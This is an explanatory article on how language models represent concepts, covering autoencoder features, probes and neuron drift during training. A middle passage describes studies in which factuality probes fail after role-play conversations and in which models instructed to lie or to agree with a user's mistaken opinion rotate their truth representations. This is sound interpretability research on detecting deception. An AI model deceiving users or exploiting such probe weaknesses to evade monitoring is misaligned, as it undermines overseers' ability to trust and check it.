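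The stable features mattered more to GPT-2's predictions than the unstable ones. When the researchers removed some stable features from the reconstructed states and gave what remained back to GPT-2, it became noticeably worse at predicting the next word. Removing four times as many unstable features made much less difference, although the larger number more than offset their being active less often (0.18% of the time, compared with 0.44%). Stable features often corresponded to phrases or groups of related meanings, and unstable ones to fragments of words or punctuation. The stable directions must therefore contain information that GPT-2 needs for its predictions, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 processes each of them as a unit.

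### Some features or all of them

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, separated two versions of the claim that networks represent features as directions. The weak version covers some or many features, and the strong version covers all or nearly all of them. Smith thought there was considerable evidence for the weak version but considered the strong one much more speculative, because finding many features that are directions does not rule out other kinds of representation. Autoencoders are especially poor evidence for the strong version, since they can only describe a state as a sum of directions.

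Smith's main alternative is that a network can know something *tacitly*, a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may always move its knights correctly without having a feature for the rule about knights, because many small circuits together produce the right moves. A researcher who listed every active feature would not find the rule. Plaut and McClelland made a similar point about brains when they argued that knowledge is in the connections between neurons rather than in their activity.

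In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong would have been a better title". He now regards sparse autoencoders as useful for exploration but not for finding a model's true variables. He thinks one objection was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis in which each feature has a single meaning: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, what makes the feature understand it?

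That objection seems right against anyone who says the feature fully explains understanding. A localist can make the smaller claim that the concept is located in the feature, which gets its meaning from what activates it and what it goes on to affect. A localist can say the same about grandmother cells. Tacit knowledge is a more serious problem for localism because it has no feature to locate.

### The days of the week

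Even an explicit feature may need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature with several dimensions *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude could be independent, so a representation of places might reduce to two one-dimensional features. If no such split exists, the feature is *irreducible*.

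Their clearest example is a circle of weekdays. If Monday is day 0, day d is at

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62 and differ only in the second. Engels and colleagues tested the circle with questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31. The researchers changed only the position on the circle in an early layer and replaced the rest of the state with its average. The answer changed almost as much as when they replaced the whole state with that of another day, so the circle contained nearly everything about the day that the models used for the task. GPT-2 also had a circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so finding a circle is not enough to show that a model can calculate with it.

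Engels and colleagues also found that "very late on Monday" shifted the state towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta and colleagues doubt this interpretation. In their tests with clock times, the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, although adjacent days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts about as large. Uncertainty about which day it was did not produce states between the days either.

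They moved the state around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured the effect on the output. The output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the circle like seven spokes. When they did the same at a late layer, the output changed more smoothly.

Later layers respond in almost the same way to a range of states around each weekday. This is close to what the second and fourth premises of the argument about recurring thoughts require, but the boundaries of the range come from the network's nonlinear processing, not from the null space of a single weighted sum. The range is also small enough that all the states in it resemble one another, and the experiment gives no evidence that "Monday" could return as an entirely different pattern.

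### Different features from the same activity

The strong hypothesis also implies that there is a correct list of features to find, so two autoencoders trained on the same activity should produce roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched the latents in one autoencoder with those in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

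Autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while those with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders on Pythia, they found about 35% of the features in only one of them. At least one of these features was interpretable. It was active for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in another run was about fragments inside longer words.

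These percentages depend on the method. Smaller autoencoders agreed more, longer training increased agreement, and an older design that penalises the total activity of the latents was more stable than the newer one that keeps only the k most active. Gerasimov and colleagues' 75% is for a different model, a smaller autoencoder and a less strict rule. Still, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, if different runs find different features, they can't all be finding the true ones. Agreement wouldn't be strong evidence that the features are true either, because two autoencoders could both learn "blue square" for the same reason.

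Two sparse autoencoders can reconstruct the same activity almost equally well while dividing it into quite different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of activity with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, those trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activity nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of their features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

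The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on its size. Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoders had been missing information. Others were finer versions or combinations of latents that the smaller ones already had. To break down the combinations, the researchers trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents. It described each direction using about four of 2,304 simpler ones. For Albert Einstein, these included directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E.

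These descriptions captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of "Einstein" may not be made of these parts. But the example shows that a code of directions, like a code of neurons, is local only relative to a chosen set of items. The large autoencoder has a direction just for Einstein, while the simpler set represents him as a pattern over shared directions. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task and doubt that there is a single correct one.

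### Neurons, directions or subspaces

For language models, the claim that each concept has its own neuron is mostly false. Some neurons are selective, but polysemantic ones are common, and superposition explains why even an ideal choice of axes might not give each feature its own axis. The claim that concepts correspond to directions has more support. Directions such as the one for time of day affect the output predictably, and different autoencoders find many of the same directions. But the evidence doesn't support the idea that every concept has a direction or that there is one correct list of directions.

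A localist could make the weaker claim that the same *subspace* (a set of directions, such as a plane) returns. Suppose one autoencoder has three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The features in each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between features from different sets is 0.67, so none of the features would count as having returned under a threshold of 0.7.

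Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2. The unstable features rarely returned individually, but together they covered a similar subspace in each run. The autoencoders seem to have learned different axes within the same region. That region had an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so a concept that could be anywhere in it would hardly have a definite location.

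The weekday plane is far more specific, since it has only two dimensions and changing the state within it changes the model's answer. Gupta and colleagues also checked it against 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text. The states formed seven clusters with few states between them, and a change of context moved all seven together without rotating them. But Monday shares both dimensions with the other six days, so it corresponds to a region within the plane, and the states in that region need not be identical.

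## How the activity for one concept varies in AI models

Unlike a brain, a language model can return to exactly the same state. If its weights are fixed and you give it the same text twice, every neuron has the same activation both times, except for rounding differences, which arise because computers store numbers with limited precision and may add them up in a different order. The model's replies can still vary because chatbots usually choose each next word at random, using probabilities the network has already calculated.

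The third premise, that nothing forces the network back to the same state, is therefore false for a fixed model processing a fixed text. The state can differ only if the model or the text changes. "Recalling" a concept can then mean that it comes up in another sentence, at another point in a conversation, or at another stage of training.

### The words that come before

A language model has a separate population state for each token at each layer. A step called *attention* mixes information from other tokens into that state. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, attention compares a query vector with a set of key vectors, turns the similarities into weights, and uses them to average a set of value vectors.

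Suppose the state for "grandmother" starts as (10, 0). Attention adds 0.75 times the word's own value vector, (4, 0), and 0.25 times the value vector of an earlier word. If that word is "kitchen", with the value (0, 8), the state becomes (13, 2). If it is "garden", with the value (0, −8), the state becomes (13, −2). Neuron 2's activation differs between the two sentences, but a readout of neuron 1 alone gives 13 in both.

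In a model that reads from left to right, only earlier words can affect the states at a given word. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that if two texts begin with the same n symbols, the states at those n positions are the same in every layer. "My grandmother baked bread" and "My grandmother sold her car" therefore produce the same states at "grandmother".

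Some things a person would count as one concept don't have a single direction across contexts, although the kitchen example assumes that grandmother does. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) looked for a direction for the relation between a part and a whole. Pairs with the same type of part-whole relation had similar directions, but the directions differed greatly between types. For example, a wheel's relation to a car and a player's relation to a team could have little in common in the model, although English uses "part of" for both. The model may have no single concept of a part, or it may represent the concept as something other than a direction.

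### Answers that change sides during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how a model represents whether an answer is factual. They mainly used Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They gave it yes/no questions, each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its state as it processed the answer. This let them compare the states for a true and a false answer even when the model would never have given one of them.

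They then trained a linear readout, or *probe*, to separate true answers from false ones, using general questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Suppose the probe gives the true answer to a question a score of 3 and the false answer −2. The margin for that question is the difference, 5. A negative margin means the probe rates the false answer as more factual.

The first probe failed easily. When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and included two examples of deliberately wrong answers, the margins became negative. The probe might have been detecting the answer that the situation called for, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore trained a second probe to identify the true answers both with and without the opposite-day prompt.

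The second probe also failed, this time in two longer conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had not produced either conversation, but the researchers presented them to the model as if it had. The margin for general questions stayed positive. The margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's own answers also changed:

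| Questions | Correct answers without the conversation | Correct answers after it |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% (both conversations) |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The model answers differently here, so its states should differ too. During drift in brains, by contrast, the neurons change while behaviour stays the same.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar subjects had much less effect, perhaps because the model was clearly writing fiction. The results were similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion-parameter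 version showed little change.

At the same point in the conversation as the reversals, the probe still separated true from false answers to general questions, so the direction probably still represented something like factuality. The model changed where it placed particular answers along that direction. It could have come to treat "Yes, I experience qualia" (subjective experiences) as true for the character it was playing. The reversals therefore don't show that factuality moved to different neurons.

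Another experiment suggests that the effect of a direction can also change. The researchers found a direction that predicted whether the model was about to answer "Yes". With no earlier conversation, pushing the state along this direction made "Yes" more likely. The push had the same effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "No" more likely. This shows that an intervention's effect can reverse, but the experiment covered only two conversations and used a different direction from the factuality probe.

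The researchers list other limits. They tested few conversations and few concepts, and asking the question might have changed the model's role. They measured factuality after the answer was in the text, so they could not easily test whether the representation had caused that answer. They also don't know how the model makes these changes.

### Rotation from layer to layer

Lampinen and colleagues compared different points in a conversation, while Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, followed the representation of factuality from layer to layer as a model processed a single prompt. At each layer, they subtracted the average state for false statements from the average state for true ones to get a direction for factuality. They did this once with a prompt to be honest and once with a prompt to lie, then compared the two directions.

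In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions for honesty and lying were nearly parallel once the model had separated true statements from false ones. In the middle layers, the direction for lying began to turn away from the direction for honesty, passing through a right angle and ending up nearly opposite. A probe trained on a late layer while the model was honest would therefore tend to label true statements false when the model was lying.

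The direction also rotated when the prompt told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In a task unrelated to truth, the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view, and the left-right direction rotated too. The researchers did not see this pattern when the model gave false answers for lack of knowledge. There, the true and false statements were less well separated to begin with, and the states formed curves in the later layers.

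Yang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible by copying the activity of a few *attention heads*, the separate units that carry out attention, from lying runs into honest ones. A handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in the answers, and the rotation increased along with it. Copying the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, not that the rotation makes the model lie.

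Whether a model represents the truth of a statement with the same state each time therefore depends partly on the layer. The early layers represent "this is true" in much the same way whether the model is about to answer truthfully or lie. The late layers must produce a different word when the model lies, so their states cannot all be the same.

### Echoes of one concept

Two directions for the same concept can also be present at the same moment. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, asked how a network could represent an ordered pair. Simply adding the two items' vectors leads to the binding problem, because the sum is the same in either order. One solution is to transform the second vector before adding it:

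z = x + Ay

Here x and y are the two items and A is a fixed matrix. Suppose "tall" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "funny" is (0, 1, 0, 0), and A swaps the first two entries with the last two. If the current person is tall and the previous one was funny, the state is (1, 0, 0, 1). If the current person is funny and the previous one was tall, it is (0, 1, 1, 0). "Tall" activates neuron 1 in the first case and neuron 3 in the second, and the two states have no active neuron in common.

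Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates *echo* vectors. A sparse autoencoder trained on these states would probably find twice as many features as there are concepts, because it would count each echo as a separate feature. If the model uses the two copies differently, the direction that best predicts its behaviour could also be a poor one for changing that behaviour. They proposed this as an open question and did not measure it in a real model.

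Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, also found that Qwen3-32B represents "this character is brave" and "the last character was brave" in largely unrelated directions. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, and gave each character one of fifteen traits, such as bravery or patience. They then trained several linear readouts on the model's activity at the end of each sentence to identify the trait of every character described so far. One readout specialised in the current character and another in the previous one, and the weights of these two had a correlation of 0.11.

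The second direction was not just a rotated copy of the first. A rotation would have preserved the similarities between traits, but the similarities in the two readouts had a correlation of only 0.34. Errors in estimating the weights could explain some of the mismatch. A matrix that stretches some directions more than others could also explain it, so the result does not rule out a version of Wattenberg and Viégas's formula.

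The model used the two copies for different purposes. The previous-character copy helped it identify who came next in a list and detect whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits. But changing this copy had almost no effect when the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, even though a probe could read the trait from it. For that question, the model used the copy stored with the original character.

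This is good evidence that a single model can have two very different patterns for one concept. It is weaker evidence for the argument about recurring thoughts, because the fourth premise fails. Later stages respond differently to the two patterns, and "she is tall" is a different thought from "the person before her was tall".

### Carriers that keep changing during training

A model's weights change continually during training, so a model in training is more like an animal whose neurons researchers follow for weeks. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) tested whether the same parts of a model keep carrying a concept once the model has learned it. The model was OpenCoder-1.5B, which writes computer programs, and the concepts were 169 constructs of the programming language Python, such as a "for" loop or the function "len".

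OpenCoder has 147,456 neurons of the type Wilam measured. For each construct, Wilam compared each neuron's average activation when the construct was doing its normal job with its activation when the same word appeared elsewhere, for example in a comment. The 7,373 neurons (5%) with the largest differences were the construct's carriers.

Two sets of carriers may differ just because the test programs differ. Wilam therefore measured each set twice at the same stage of training, using two versions of the test programs. The two sets shared about 84% of their neurons, while two random sets of this size would share 5%. A difference of 16% could come from measurement alone, so Wilam subtracted this from the differences between stages.

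Wilam analysed 35 saved versions of the model, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens of training. For 16 of the constructs, the grammar limits which token can come next. Python requires a colon after "for x in y", for example. The model's error at those places therefore measures whether it has learned the construct. The error reached its lowest level by 84 billion tokens, about 4% of the way through training. It then stayed flat in 20 of 24 series of measurements and rose slightly in the other four.

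However, the carriers kept changing. After subtracting measurement differences, 40% of them changed over 20,000 to 30,000 training steps early in this later period, and the figure was still 30% by the end. None of the 169 constructs reached a point after which its carriers stayed the same.

To see whether the model needed these neurons, Wilam removed them and measured how much more the error rose than when random neurons were removed instead. The error is in nats, where an increase of 0.40 means that the probability the model gives to the right token falls by about a third. These are the median results:

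| Stage at which Wilam identified the carriers | Stage at which Wilam removed them | Extra error compared with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion tokens | 4.19 billion tokens | 0.06 nats |
| 84 billion tokens | 84 billion tokens | 0.25 nats |
| 2.03 trillion tokens | 2.03 trillion tokens | 0.40 nats |
| 84 billion tokens | 2.03 trillion tokens | 0.14 nats |

The model came to depend more on its current carriers, even though its performance stayed the same. Only 14% of the carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end, about the same as the overlap between two different constructs (a median of 13%). Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing those earlier carriers at the end from the effect of removing random neurons.

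The old carriers may still have had some effect, though clearly less than the current ones. The comparison covered only 14 constructs, and the 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.42 nats. For four of the constructs, removing the old carriers did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets.

About 57% of neurons' departures from a set ended in a return, compared with 17% for similar neurons that had also been outside the set. But the whole set never came back. Each construct therefore seems to have a large pool of neurons that can carry it, with different ones in the set at different times. This resembles the pool of interchangeable grandmother cells, except that these neurons are not dedicated to one construct. There are 169 sets, each containing 5% of the neurons, so the average neuron belongs to more than eight sets.

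Some of the change may also have been an improvement. Python keywords have different tokens when they are indented, and the overlap between the carriers for the two versions of "for" rose during training from 44% to 59% of the highest value the measurement allowed. The model may have been moving from representing particular tokens towards representing the loop itself, so the late representation may not be equivalent to the early one.

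The result contradicted Wilam's prediction, made before the analysis, that the carriers would settle. But after seeing the data, Wilam corrected the rule for detecting settling. Under the original rule, twelve constructs appeared to settle at the same late stage because the last versions of the model were being compared with versions closer to them in time. Wilam tested the corrected rule by adding artificial settling to the measurements. The rule detected over 99% of sudden cases but no gradual ones that began at 1 trillion tokens or later, so some carriers might have been starting to settle near the end of training.

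The paper is a single-author preprint about one training run of one model. The results for error and removal come from at most 16 constructs. Code constructs also differ from concepts in general, because grammar fixes what a "for" loop does, while a model can use what it knows about grandmothers in many different ways.

### How weights can move without changing the output

A network can change its carriers without changing its behaviour if the changes in one layer cancel the changes in another. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this in networks with two layers of weights and no thresholds. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden state W₁x, and the second turns that into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix A,

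W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

The network can therefore replace W₁ with AW₁, which changes its hidden states, and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, which undoes the change.

Suppose W₁ leaves the two inputs unchanged, and W₂ adds the first hidden neuron's activation to twice the second's. If A adds the second neuron's activation to the first's, the new second layer has weights of 1 and 1 instead of 1 and 2.

| Input | Old hidden state | New hidden state | Output of both networks |
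|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 1) | 5 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 4 |

For the second input, the first hidden neuron's activation has changed from 0 to 2. This change could happen gradually. If A adds t times the second neuron's activation to the first's, and t rises from 0 to 1 in tiny steps, the second layer's weights at each step are 1 and 2 − t, and the output stays the same throughout.

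Here the readout changes along with the hidden states, unlike when activity moves in a null space. With the old weights, 1 and 2, both new hidden states would give 6, so the output would not distinguish the two inputs.

Braun and colleagues showed that a network's hidden states can vary widely without affecting its performance. They built a network that places items in a hierarchy, and chose weights that made its hidden states form the outline of an elephant when plotted. The network still did the task perfectly. If the network also has to keep its weights as small as possible, the similarities between hidden states are fixed, and the whole set can only be rotated or reflected. A rotation can still change the activity of individual neurons a great deal.

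Their equations don't apply directly to language models, whose neurons have thresholds or similar nonlinear steps. Adding one neuron's activation to another before such a step can change the output in a way that the next layer can't undo. Some changes never affect the network's output, such as swapping two neurons along with all their connections. Braun and colleagues found similar patterns in simulations of nonlinear networks. They also found that networks that must tolerate random errors in their weights have much less freedom to vary their activity.

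Even after a network has learned a task, each new training example can change its weights slightly. These changes cancel out only on average, so the weights can keep moving. Pashakhanloo (2025) studied this effect in small networks in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*. After one of these networks was fully trained, an example changed its weights only if the example contained both something the network represented and something it had learned to ignore. The product of these two parts gave the size of the change. The more variation there was in what the network ignored, the faster its representations drifted.

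A simple version of this explanation doesn't fit OpenCoder very well. Earlier theory predicted slower drift for frequent inputs, but the carriers of common constructs changed as quickly as those of rare ones. Random drift at a constant learning rate should also have kept a steady speed, whereas OpenCoder's carriers changed more slowly as training went on. Wilam suggests that noise moves the weights within a gradually shrinking region of equivalent solutions. Wilam developed this explanation after the analysis and proposes training the same model twice, with different learning-rate schedules, to help test it.

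### Neurons that persist

Other researchers have found neurons that change much less. Gurnee and colleagues described "universal" neurons, which have close matches in models trained from different random starting weights. Wilam reports that Nandan and colleagues followed such neurons in five training runs of GPT-2 Small and found that over 80% persisted between 100,000 and 300,000 steps. Yao and colleagues studied how Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. They found that the number of important neurons fell from 555 to a few dozen, which then mostly stayed the same, although the attention heads involved kept changing.

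These results are compatible with OpenCoder's because they concern different groups of neurons. Researchers select universal neurons because they recur across models. Wilam's sets contain thousands of neurons, which Wilam chose because they responded to a construct, not because they affected the output. Even after 86% of a set has gone, about 1,000 of its original neurons remain, and these could easily include a few dozen stable and important ones.

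But if a small, stable group of neurons carried most of a concept, the old carriers would have included that group, and removing them should still have done serious damage at the end. Across the 14 constructs, the damage was too small to distinguish from the damage done by removing random neurons, although a few constructs may be exceptions. Subject-verb agreement could have a small, stable group of carriers while a typical Python construct does not. Nobody has used both methods on the same model and the same concept.

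### When to repeat a measurement

If a model's weights and the text haven't changed, repeating a measurement gives the same result apart from rounding differences, so there is no need to repeat it. A probe can also be reused on new text of the kind it was trained on, at the same layer and the same kind of position in the text, if it passes a test on examples that weren't used to train it.

Researchers need to retest a probe in each new context, using questions about the subject of that context. In Gemma, the factuality probe still worked on general science questions after the chakras conversation, so testing it only on those would have missed the reversal. For the same reason, researchers need to test a probe for a character's traits both where the text describes that character and where it describes the next one.

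Feature dictionaries, the lists of directions that sparse autoencoders produce, have the same weakness. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers normally assume a feature keeps its meaning throughout a text. A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that it does. If the directions for "grandmother" and "neighbour" changed places during further training, the dictionary would reconstruct the model's states as well as before, but both labels would be wrong. To check a label, researchers have to look at which texts now activate the feature and how changing the feature affects the output.

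A probe may stop working after a model is trained further, even if the model performs as well as before, because the activity that carries a concept can change. Wilam reports that a linear probe could identify the constructs with over 99% accuracy at three stages of training, but doesn't say whether it was the same probe each time. The result therefore shows that the information remained available, but not that the same probe could detect it at all three stages.

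Removal tests also go out of date as a model trains. If removing the neurons that carried a concept in an earlier version does little damage, the model may now be using other neurons for it. Even late in OpenCoder's training, about 46% of the neurons carrying a construct differed after another 84 to 126 billion tokens. When Wilam measured the same version of the model twice, 16% differed.
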